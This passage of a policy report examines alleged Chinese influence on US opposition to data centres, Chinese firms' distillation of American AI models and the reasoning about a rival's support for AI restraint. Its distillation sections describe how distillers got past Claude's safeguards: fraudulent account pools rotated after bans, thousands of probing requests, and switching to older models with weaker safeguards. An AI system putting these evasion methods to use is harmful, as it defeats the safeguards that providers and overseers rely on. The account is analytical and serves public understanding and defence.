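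The institute counts 21 PSL campaigns against data centres in 14 states. It classifies 14 campaigns as successful, five as active and two as failed. Its figure of $23.6 billion in stalled investment comes from five projects.

| Place | Value | Outcome | The party's role, according to the institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeForest, Wisconsin | $12 billion | Village declared the project "not feasible"; developer withdrew | Backed residents alongside a local group |
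| Prince George's County, Maryland | $5 billion | County paused permits, later adopted a two-year moratorium | Led the campaign |
| Tucson, Arizona | $3.6 billion | Council refused annexation; project moved to land outside the city | Worked with a local coalition and another socialist group |
| Chandler, Arizona | $2 billion | Council refused rezoning | Turned residents out at city hall |
| Franklin Township, Indiana | $1 billion | Google withdrew before a vote | Amplified a campaign that residents led |

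The institute describes the party as a "critical mobilizer" in all five places, which seems to conflict with its own notes on Franklin Township. DeForest accounts for just over half the total, but a Wisconsin Watch investigation of the deal's confidentiality agreements also damaged that project. The total falls to $7 billion if we count only the two places where the institute says the party led or names no partner. The Tucson project continued at another site, so the company lost time rather than the whole investment.

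The party's record of wins does not show how much it contributed. Organisers have good reason to join disputes where residents are already angry, and those campaigns would often succeed without them. Isolating the party's effect would require comparing the disputes it joined with similar ones it stayed out of.

Lyman has ties to the industry. He was public policy director at Riot Platforms, which owns and runs large data centres, and Popular Information reports that Riot and other companies in the industry sponsored the institute's 2026 summit. He also wrote speeches for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. These ties are a reason to check his claims, most of which rest on tax returns and local news that others can consult. Lyman himself writes that much of the opposition is "indisputably authentic".

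### What the investigations have found

Republicans in Congress began investigating Singham's network before the dispute over data centres became a national issue. In September 2025 Jason Smith, who chairs the House Ways and Means Committee, called the People's Forum, a nonprofit in the network, a likely Chinese-funded propaganda arm. His committee held a hearing in February 2026 on foreign influence in nonprofits. In April the committee and the chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party asked the Internal Revenue Service to examine the network's tax-exempt groups.

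After Lyman's first report, the requests began to focus on AI. On 4 June the leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI and a presidential advisory council to investigate foreign efforts to block data centres. On 10 June Cotton (2026), a Republican senator from Arkansas, asked the Justice Department to do the same. In September Lyman told a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee that China was using influence operations to win the AI race.

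Two later documents present a police accusation as an established finding. In a 2024 chargesheet against the Indian news site NewsClick, the Delhi police accused the Chinese government of being the "ultimate paymaster" of Singham's network. A chargesheet is an accusation for a court to test. Lyman describes it accurately at first, but in his conclusion he writes that the payments were "judicially identified" as coming from the Chinese government. Cotton's letter says that "various investigations have found" China to be the paymaster.

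By late June 2026 none of this had led to a FARA charge, and Lyman had reported in May that no group in the network had lost its tax exemption. Unnamed sources told Fox News that federal prosecutors in Manhattan were using a grand jury to investigate Singham's finances. Outlook India's summary of that report lists wire fraud, bank fraud and money laundering among the suspected offences. The prosecutors' office declined to comment. A subpoena shows that prosecutors want records, and even a fraud charge would not establish that China had directed anyone to oppose a data centre.

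Lyman argues that the public record already meets the legal threshold for registration, and that the government's inaction reflects policy rather than a lack of evidence. Policy may be part of the explanation, since in February 2025 the Attorney General told prosecutors to limit criminal FARA charges to conduct resembling traditional espionage. But the evidence he cites, such as shared offices and articles posted on each other's sites, shows that the groups work with one another, not that they take orders from abroad.

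### Landover as a test of causation

The party did more in Landover, Maryland, than in most of the places on the institute's list. Lerner Enterprises, a property developer, proposed a $5 billion data-centre campus there, on the site of a closed shopping mall in Prince George's County. Taylor Frazier McCollum, who lived nearby, started an online petition against it in June 2025. The petition had 100 signatures after two months, according to Black Explosion News' *‘I’m doing it for our collective future’* (2026), and 180 before the PSL posted a video about her, according to RedState.

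The Diamondback (2025) reported that the petition had more than 20,000 signatures by 18 September. The county executive had already suspended data-centre permits, and the council had voted unanimously for a six-month pause. In July 2026 the county adopted a two-year moratorium.

The party sought out Frazier McCollum a few weeks after she published the petition, according to a later Diamondback article quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Meet The Woman Who Helped Derail A $5 Billion Maryland Data Center* (2026). Townhall's *A ‘Grassroots’ Effort That Blocked a $5 Billion Data Center in Maryland* (2026) reports that the party then trained residents at a library, canvassed, held town halls and supplied signs. Frazier McCollum told television station 7News that the video had helped the petition reach more people. She also said she had received no money from outside groups connected to China.

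How much the video helped the petition depends on when it appeared. The Diamondback places it in September, but Frazier McCollum (2025) wrote in *Next steps in the fight!* that the petition already had 12,705 signatures on 7 September. Either the video brought in some 12,500 people within a week, or many of them had signed before it appeared. Change.org, which hosted the petition, could probably settle this with its daily totals and a record of the links that signers followed. Others were spreading the campaign too, and *Stop the Data Center at Landover Mall*, a page from the environmental group Nature Forward, collects TikTok and Instagram posts about it.

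A larger petition might still have made no difference to the council. *Maryland county adopts a two-year moratorium on data center development* (Azha, 2026) reports that Krystal Oriadha, the council chair, said she had always supported a full ban and that the two-year pause was a compromise. She said the mall proposal had "awakened everyone" and complained that residents were paying higher electricity rates because of data centres in neighbouring areas. The county also had a reason to approve the project, because it faced a $147 million deficit and expected tax revenue from the site, according to Streetcar Suburbs News.

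Azha reports that three nearby counties, Montgomery, Frederick and Baltimore, had also paused data-centre development in the weeks before the July vote. None of them is on the institute's list of PSL campaigns, so a Maryland county could evidently do so without the party. The comparison is imperfect because those counties may have copied Prince George's, which first acted in September 2025.

Other groups in the county also opposed the project. A letter against it from the Party for Socialism and Liberation (PSL) and other groups carried the names of Indivisible Prince George's County and several local environmental organisations. The NAACP, the civil rights organisation, published its own critical assessment. Some of the PSL's organisers were local, including Toya Beacham, a county resident quoted in The Washington Informer. These groups would still have objected without the PSL, though perhaps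 with fewer people at the door of the September meeting.

The party probably made the petition grow faster, and it may have brought forward the first pause. It is less likely to have caused the two-year moratorium, which the council adopted when several neighbours were also stopping projects. A Marxist party has its own reasons to campaign against a $5 billion development, so to show that China caused either decision, investigators would need evidence that Chinese officials directed or paid Singham, that he passed the instructions or money to the party, and that the party acted in Landover because of it.

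### Opposition outside the party's reach

More than 500 American jurisdictions have banned or restricted data centres, according to Popular Information, and the institute's report shows the PSL organising in 11 of them, or about 2%. That is good evidence against House Speaker Mike Johnson's claim that the opposition is a "Chinese psyop", but weaker evidence about any single county, where a few dozen committed organisers can matter a great deal. Masley, who otherwise dismisses the allegations, accepts that such groups have helped to block projects "in one or two places", alongside many angry locals.

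National opinion is also far too hostile for such a small party to be the cause. Gallup found in March 2026 that 71% of Americans would oppose an AI data centre in their area, including 48% who would strongly oppose it. In Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, support for building new ones fell from 69% in 2023 to 35% in April 2026. Masley thinks the reaction was predictable because a new industry associated with billionaires was putting up huge buildings that use as much power as cities, while its customers were scattered and invisible to the people living next door.

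The opposition crosses party lines, so it is hard to explain as the work of a Marxist network. By December 2025, Roytburg (2025) was reporting on a backlash in Republican strongholds. In Republican Utah, the state senate president demanded that Kevin O'Leary cut his Box Elder County project by 75%, and O'Leary agreed to roughly halve it. Some Democrats, meanwhile, oppose a national moratorium. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia called the Sanders bill "idiocy", and Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania called it "China First".

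About three-quarters of voters in the November midterms opposed a new data centre in their community, according to Associated Press figures that Meyrat (2026) cites in *The AI industry's biggest mistake is treating voters like idiots*. Meyrat, a conservative, thinks the PSL's connections deserve scrutiny but notes that elected officials made the decisions in Landover. Industry groups that blame China for the opposition conceded to Axios, in *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim*, that they could not say precisely how many of the hostile posts came from China and its proxies.

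### Chip exports and the courts

A rival can also try to loosen restrictions that hurt it. Singham's network has opposed American controls on chip exports for longer than it has opposed data centres. Tricontinental, a research institute he funds, criticised American pressure on China's semiconductor industry in November 2021, a year before the first controls on AI chips. In April 2023 it opened a newsletter with a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson's attack on the controls. This work fits China's interests more closely than a zoning dispute does, because the controls directly affect Chinese companies. Lyman offers no evidence that the work changed American policy.

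The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips, had helped Chinese companies evade the export controls. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that anyone had diverted its chips. Even if the allegation is true, buying restricted chips through an intermediary is different from persuading officials to change the rules. The more visible pressure to change them came from Nvidia, an American company that argued openly for the right to sell to China. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let it sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

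Chinese technology companies have used democratic courts, but the best-known cases do not concern AI. In 2019 the telecoms equipment maker Huawei brought a defamation complaint in France against Valérie Niquet, a researcher who had spoken on television about its ties to the Chinese state. Such a suit can discourage other researchers from speaking, even if the company loses. Huawei also challenged an American ban on government purchases of its equipment, but a federal judge in Texas dismissed the case in 2020. After the phone maker Xiaomi sued over restrictions on American investment in the company, a judge in Washington suspended them in 2021 because the government's evidence was weak. The plaintiffs in these cases were companies rather than the Chinese state, and Xiaomi's success shows why a foreign plaintiff is not in itself a sign of legal warfare.

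## What do rivals take from open research and open access to AI models?

The best-documented way Chinese AI companies learn from American models is by buying access to them, usually through accounts that hide the customer's identity. American companies have published counts of this traffic since February 2026. There is less evidence of stolen trade secrets, and it comes from a few court cases and breaches. Knowledge also spreads abroad through published papers, open-weight models and researchers who change jobs, almost always legally.

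### How distillation works

NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, gives a simple example of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, which produced 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to improve Qwen2.5-72B, an existing model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They could then reuse the examples without paying OpenAI again.

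Distillation gives a developer some of a stronger model's skills, but not its parameters, its code or the chips it runs on. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explained in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of training. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely on it too heavily will depend on others' breakthroughs.

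Distillation is an ordinary technique. Google distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Flash versions, and academics distil commercial models for research. American companies object when competitors distil their models, because their terms of service forbid customers to use the models' answers to build rival products. Doing so is a breach of contract, but not clearly a crime. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global (2026) that neither American nor Chinese law defines distillation clearly enough for a lawsuit, which is why the companies lobbied instead. Toner thinks a court might treat distillation as improper acquisition of a trade secret if it recreated a competitor's training data.

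Buying access with stolen credit cards is illegal whatever the buyer does with the answers, and Anthropic reports that many of the accounts depend on such fraud. American export controls do not cover large-scale distillation, according to *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026). In October 2026, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would have a federal standards agency define distillation attacks with the industry (MeriTalk, *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*).

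### The disclosed campaigns

Anthropic does not let Chinese companies use its Claude models. In February 2026 it accused three of them of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get Claude's answers to more than 16 million requests. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), MiniMax sent most of the requests, and when Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

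In June, Anthropic told senators that Alibaba had conducted 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks, according to *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026). In September, the distillation section of Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave much larger numbers. All the figures below are minimums.

| Company | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September |
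|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no figure |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | none | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | none | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

The September figures add up to about 190 million, nearly twelve times the February total. Part of the increase may come from better detection, and the total overstates how much training data the companies gained. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its research tools. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work, although they saved at least some of these answers for training.

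That last practice exposed Chinese secrets to an American company. Anthropic reports that a Moonshot customer, probably linked to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage of a single person to what the customer thought was Moonshot's model, but Moonshot forwarded the request to Claude.

Other American companies have made similar complaints. OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security, and Google has also reported distillation attempts. In July, a White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Fable, one of Anthropic's strongest models, to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*).

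In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of words that models process) since at least late 2024. Its executive summary calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. The advisory also disputes DeepSeek's well-known claim to have trained a model for $5.6 million, on the ground that this sum leaves out the cost of the distilled data. Caixin Global reports that OpenAI and Anthropic championed the investigation, so the advisory may not be wholly independent of those two companies' accounts.

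The agencies think the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this does not mean the government directed them. A Chinese company has an obvious commercial reason to copy a better product without an order from Beijing. The documents that Reuters reviewed do show the government encouraging distillation, but mainly to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. On this evidence, the campaigns look more like industrial copying that the state tolerates than a state operation.

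### How much does distillation contribute?

Toner told senators in April that distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese companies keep up, which is hard to reconcile with the agencies' word "core". She also warned against assuming that Chinese advances rest on theft, because Chinese scientists are "genuinely innovative". The number of exchanges cannot settle the disagreement, since it measures how much a company collected rather than how much its model improved. Measuring the improvement would require training the same model with and without the distilled data.

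Anthropic says its own research found that distillation brings large gains in areas such as coding and reasoning, even with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected. But Anthropic has long supported export controls, and it argues that distillation makes them look less effective than they are. In *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?* (2026), Kevin Xu, an investor and writer who visited most of China's leading AI laboratories, rejects the common belief that China has an advantage in data. If he is right, good training examples from a stronger model would be very valuable to Chinese laboratories, which may be why some of them distill.

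A team led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences tested how readily Chinese models would show signs of a foreign origin. Alibaba's Qwen-Max gave its name as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. These answers suggest such an origin, but the models could also have learned them from the many chatbot conversations that people post online.

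Distillation probably helps, though nobody has shown publicly how many months it saves. It does not remove the need for chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad.

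Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, they told American officials they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), a Global Times article, quotes a Chinese industry expert who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder".

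Critics in the West see a double standard, because American companies trained their models on other people's work without asking. Anthropic itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case (Fortune, 2026). In July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others published a letter asking policymakers not to confuse normal model development with unauthorised copying. The charge of hypocrisy weakens the companies' moral complaint, but it does not excuse the fake accounts or affect whether rivals would follow a democracy more closely if it slowed down.

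### What the companies' defences have achieved

The defences Anthropic describes have delayed and diverted the copying but have not ended it. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. In a separate case, a Chinese laboratory sent more than 12,000 test requests. Claude's safeguards stopped the vast majority, but the few that succeeded were enough for the laboratory to begin a larger campaign.

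Zhipu tried to distil Fable's cybersecurity skills but gave up after stronger safeguards degraded its results. Its employees judged the safeguards to be weaker on an older Claude model and on another American company's leading model, so they switched to those. One company's defences can push the problem onto its competitors, which is a good argument for common standards.

Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which it does not offer to the general public. A company that holds back a finished model until it passes a safety test also prevents foreign developers from training their own models on its answers in the meantime. So at least one form of restraint reduces the copying that people often cite as a reason to abandon restraint, though customers at home have to wait as well.

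Tighter checks also burden honest users. Toner warned that many measures against distillation would wrongly flag legitimate activity and make American products harder to buy. The three agencies suggest that companies might subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web notes that an ordinary customer suspected by mistake would unknowingly get worse answers.

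The US government has done less about distillation than its language suggests. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that Washington's plan would worry Chinese laboratories. By mid-October the United States had not put any Chinese company on its main trade blacklist for distillation, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

### Theft of trade secrets

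In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied large numbers of confidential files in 2022 and 2023, many of them about the AI chips Google designs, while secretly setting up his own company in China. Toner describes him as the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must show that the thief intended to benefit a foreign government or knew that the theft would do so, but not that the government asked for the secrets or received them.

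How much a thief gains depends on what he steals. A chip design is of limited use to someone who cannot get an advanced factory to make the chip, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, runs most of those factories. An idea about how to train a model may fit in one sentence, and using it doesn't require a chip factory. The most valuable thing to steal is the file that holds a frontier model's parameters. A thief who copied it would have the whole model, including capabilities its owner has not yet released to customers, and could modify it freely.

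None of Toner's examples of theft is of that kind. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how the company develops its technology, but OpenAI's executives believed he was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American companies. These cases show that AI companies are vulnerable, but they are weak evidence of how much the Chinese state has stolen. Spies try not to be noticed, so the public record may miss the most serious thefts. A 2024 study by the research organisation RAND identified many security improvements that AI companies could make immediately.

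Slowing AI development does not make a model easier to steal. It could make theft harder if companies used the time to improve their security, although a longer pause also gives thieves more time to profit from what they have already taken.

### Recruitment and research partnerships

Researchers take what they know with them when they change employers, and no democracy can prevent this without controlling where people work. Since 2008, China has tried to recruit them through the Thousand Talents Plan and similar programmes, which offer money and laboratories to scientists working abroad. American academics could generally join such a programme legally, but concealing it from a government funder could be a crime.

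Returning researchers explain only part of China's progress. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University studied about 200 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and about a quarter had been affiliated with an American institution. China could therefore have built much of that team without recruiting anyone from the United States.

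It is also hard to tell what each country gains and loses from joint research. In 2015 four researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing published a method for training much deeper neural networks than before, and developers everywhere adopted it. One of them, Kaiming He, later moved to the United States and now teaches at MIT. Another, Jian Sun, became chief scientist of Megvii, a Chinese facial-recognition company that the US government put on its trade blacklist in 2019. If the US government had closed the laboratory before this work, it would have kept Sun's training from Megvii, but the United States might also have lost the method and Kaiming He.

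### Papers and open-weight models

Anyone may read a published paper, and American export rules generally exempt published research. The most important example is a 2017 paper in which Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models. A paper can fully explain an idea, but it can't supply chips, and it usually leaves out much of the practical knowledge engineers need to train a very large model.

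Open-weight models give rivals more than published research does, because the user receives a working system. In June 2024, six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a model intended to process intelligence and support operational decisions. Some of the researchers were from the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research institute. The team had built ChatBIT by taking an early version of Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, and training it further on about 100,000 military dialogues. Reuters reported the work that November but could not establish whether the army had put ChatBIT into service.

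Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce the ban in China. Meta replied that one outdated American model was irrelevant when China was investing so heavily in its own AI. ChatBIT's small set of dialogues also suggests that it was an experiment rather than a finished military tool. But the case shows that publication is irreversible, because Meta could not take the model back once it learned of the work.

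A limit on the speed of development would not have prevented this, because Meta chose to publish the model. A government worried about military use would do better to restrict the release of particular models, though foreign models might take their place, since many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight. American companies also learn from Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling. DeepSeek has also published detailed accounts of its training methods. If the United States closed its research, American developers could keep reading Chinese work unless Beijing responded by closing its own, in which case American companies would lose a free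 source of research.

### What closing up costs

The United States has already tried a broad campaign against leaks from its universities and companies. In November 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative to catch spies and thieves of trade secrets. Three years later, MIT Technology Review found 77 cases with about 150 defendants, nearly 90% of whom were of Chinese heritage. Courts had convicted about a quarter of the defendants. That figure understates the prosecutors' success, because some cases were still open and some defendants were out of reach in China.

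The cases against academics went worst. Many concerned undisclosed links to Chinese institutions rather than stolen secrets. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee in 2021 after a jury failed to agree, and prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2022. They convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who had lied about his part in the Thousand Talents Plan. The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who led the review, said he had found no sign that prejudice drove the prosecutions, but that the initiative had created a harmful perception of bias. The department charged Ding two years later, so it did not need the initiative to pursue a real theft of AI secrets.

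In 2023, Yu Xie of Princeton University and colleagues published a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% said they now avoided applying. Worried scientists may have been more likely to answer, and many people who think about leaving never do. Yet in a related analysis of publication records, departures of Chinese-born scientists rose by 75% after 2018, and two-thirds of those who left went to China. The pandemic and better pay in China may explain some of the rise, but a policy meant to keep knowledge from China probably led some scientists to move there.

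The effect on leading AI researchers seems to have been smaller. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, followed 100 top Chinese AI researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still there in 2025. A new campaign of suspicion could drive some of these researchers away. They are scarce, so losing even a few could hurt the United States more than losing many less specialised scientists.

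Other democracies have chosen narrower rules. Since May 2024, Canada's federal research funders have refused grants for work on sensitive technologies, including AI, if anyone involved is currently affiliated with or supported by a listed institution. The list covers about 100 institutions with military or security ties, most in China and the rest in Russia and Iran. A Chinese-born professor in Toronto with no link to a listed institution can still apply. Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme instead requires many foreign postgraduates and researchers to get clearance before they work on subjects with military uses, but exempts citizens of the European Union, the United States and several other countries.

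The Canadian rule is easier to apply fairly because it depends on institutional links rather than nationality. It can still block harmless projects, since many Chinese universities do both civilian and military research. Neither country's rules would have stopped the distillation campaigns, which went through commercial services rather than universities.

Secrecy also does harm if companies use it to hide their models' capabilities from governments. Toner argued that Congress could require AI companies to share test results, safety plans and information about how far they have automated their own research, because very little of this overlaps with trade secrets. Companies could give the most sensitive parts to officials or independent auditors instead of publishing them, and still keep their models' parameters and training methods secret.

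## Does a rival's support for restraint count against restraint?

A rival's support for a policy is evidence that the policy is harmful, but it is strong evidence only if the rival supports harmful policies much more often than harmless ones. The Chinese accounts that criticised data centres were probably not that selective. Chinese officials have also publicly rejected American proposals to slow AI down.

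Rosen (2026), in *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*, argues that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez give China "unwitting assistance" by attacking AI infrastructure. He accepts that the covert posts had little effect, so his complaint is that the two lawmakers want something China also seems to want, not that Chinese propaganda persuaded many people. According to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*, President Trump made a similar charge in September 2026. He said AI's critics were "playing right into the hands" of people who wanted to stop the technology, and "that could also be China".

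### Where a claim comes from and whether it is true

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of rejecting a claim because of where it came from, without addressing the reasons for it. The philosophy paper *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* discusses a suggestion that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease. Even if they did, a critic would still have to find a flaw in Marx's reasons. Likewise, a critic of the claim that data centres raise electricity bills has to find a flaw in the reasons for it, even if a rival promotes it.

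The source matters more when people cannot easily check the claim. A patient who doesn't understand statistics may reasonably trust a drug trial less after learning that the manufacturer paid for it. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* describes newer research that treats the source as evidence, although textbooks have traditionally treated arguments about the source as fallacies. This research is Bayesian, meaning it studies how much a new fact should change the probability of a claim.

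*Because Hitler did it!* (Harris, Hsu and Madsen, 2012) applies this approach to the argument that something must be bad because Hitler favoured it, which has the same form as the argument about China. In three experiments, people's judgements of such arguments depended on the probabilities that matter in a Bayesian analysis.

A rival's support is also more informative if the rival knows something the public does not. The operators OpenAI caught took their facts about electricity from an American newspaper, so they had no special knowledge of whether data centres harm the United States. China's leaders, however, know more than Americans about how they would respond to an American slowdown. If they had studied the matter and secretly decided to promote one, their decision would be much better evidence against restraint than a contractor's cartoons.

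### A worked example

Suppose someone starts with a 50% estimate that a policy harms the country and then learns that a rival promotes it. Bayes' rule gives the new estimate, where *H* means that the policy is harmful and *S* means that the rival supports it:

P(H | S) = P(S | H) × P(H) ÷ [P(S | H) × P(H) + P(S | not H) × P(not H)]

An example with 100 policies, 50 harmful and 50 harmless, shows how the rule works. If the rival promotes 60% of the harmful policies and 40% of the harmless ones, it promotes 30 harmful policies and 20 harmless ones. Its support for a policy then raises the estimated probability that the policy is harmful from 50% to 30 out of 50, or 60%. If the rival still promotes 60% of the harmful policies but only 10% of the harmless ones, it promotes 30 harmful policies and 5 harmless ones, and the estimate rises to 30 out of 35, or about 86%.

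The result also depends on the starting estimate. In this table, the rival always promotes 60% of harmful policies.

| Share of harmless policies the rival promotes | Estimate after starting at 50% | Estimate after starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 10% |
| 40% | 60% | 14% |
| 10% | 86% | 40% |

Even the support of a very selective rival leaves a policy that looked safe at the outset more likely harmless than harmful.

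Operators who post on every divisive subject promote many harmless policies along with harmful ones. They choose a subject because Americans already disagree about it, so their choice is little evidence about whether either side is right. Some of the Spamouflage accounts that Graphika found posted on both sides of partisan disputes. The 60% row of the table describes an operation that supports everything, whose support for a policy should not change anyone's view of it.

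The accounts that attacked data centres were somewhat more selective because they took only one side, like the earlier accounts that attacked China's rare-earth competitors. But the people behind the data-centre posts also worked on unrelated subjects. Nobody has measured how often Chinese operators promote harmless policies, so any number is a guess. An increase like the one from 50% to 60% seems easier to defend than an increase to 86%.

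Someone who has already studied the policy in detail should change their estimate even less. An engineer who has calculated how a data centre will affect local bills learns almost nothing more about them from a fake account's opinion.

### When a good policy helps a rival

A rival may be right that a policy will help it, and the policy may still be worth adopting. Clean-air rules raise costs for American steelmakers, which helps foreign competitors that do not have to follow them. A foreign steelmaker might therefore sincerely support the rules, but Americans should still want them if they prevent enough deaths.

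Suppose a safety rule costs the United States $10 billion in lost AI revenue but prevents accidents that would have cost $30 billion. The United States is $20 billion better off, even if China gains customers that American companies lose. An American government needs to weigh all the rule's costs and benefits to decide whether it is worthwhile, and China's gain is evidence of only one of them, the lost revenue.

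Relative position matters more in military competition, because a country can grow richer and still lose a war to a rival that has gained more. In that case, a government should count the loss of military advantage against restraint. How much weight that loss deserves depends on how much of its lead the country would lose and what the rival could do in the meantime.

### What Beijing says in public

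If a rival's covert support for restraint is evidence against restraint, its public opposition should be evidence in favour. China's public response to the slowdown proposals has been mostly hostile. In September 2026, after Amodei called for pacing AI development and tightening limits on China's access to chips, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". China Daily called Altman and Musk's support for Amodei's proposal a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance (The Straits Times, *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*). The commerce ministry described Amodei's essay as proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

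Chinese commentators also suspected commercial motives. China Daily's editorial accused the American companies of wanting favourable policies at home and continued enthusiasm from investors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. In June, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D* (2026) had pointed out that Anthropic reportedly filed to go public only days before it suggested a pause. These arguments also judge the proposal by its source, but Anthropic might profit from a slowdown and still be right about the danger.

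The South China Morning Post reported similar views from a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology held the forum with Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and opposed restrictions imposed "simply because of one concern or another" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*).

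Gao did accept limits on systems that could exceed their original design or rewrite their own goals, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which summarises the Post's report. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategies, thought evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, but also wanted companies to report incidents. Both men rejected calls to slow AI down but supported other kinds of restraint.

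Other Chinese statements are closer to the American warnings. On 14 September, the day China Daily published its editorial, a Chinese standards body released a safety framework warning that AI was tending towards "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. That is one of Amodei's main worries. In an interview published in February in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi said it was "better to slow down a bit" to make AI safe, although an editor's note said the views were not necessarily the newspaper's. In 2023, several Chinese experts supported an open letter by Musk and others calling for a pause, according to South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*.

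Lyman counted the appearance of Zeng and another Chinese researcher on Sanders's panel as part of an influence campaign. But Zeng gave the February interview to a commentator from People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, so his warnings were not only for Americans. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI* addresses the suspicion that such warnings are a trick, arguing that their main effect has been on public opinion inside China. This makes it less likely that Beijing wants only Americans to worry about AI.

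### Can China reject a slowdown and still encourage one?

A government that wants its rival to slow down alone would publicly refuse to slow down itself while covertly helping the rival's domestic critics. The refusal and the help may also come from different people, because a contractor with provincial clients does not need the foreign ministry's approval for each cartoon. The public statements therefore do not prove that China opposes American restraint.

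How much Beijing's public statements count depends on whether it would have said the same thing regardless of a policy's effect on the United States. Suppose it publicly rejects 50% of the policies that would harm the United States and 75% of those that would not. If the public and covert signals are independent of each other, its rejection of a slowdown would lower the worked example's 60% estimate back to 50%. But if Beijing rejects whatever Americans propose, its rejection is not evidence either way, and the estimate stays at 60%.

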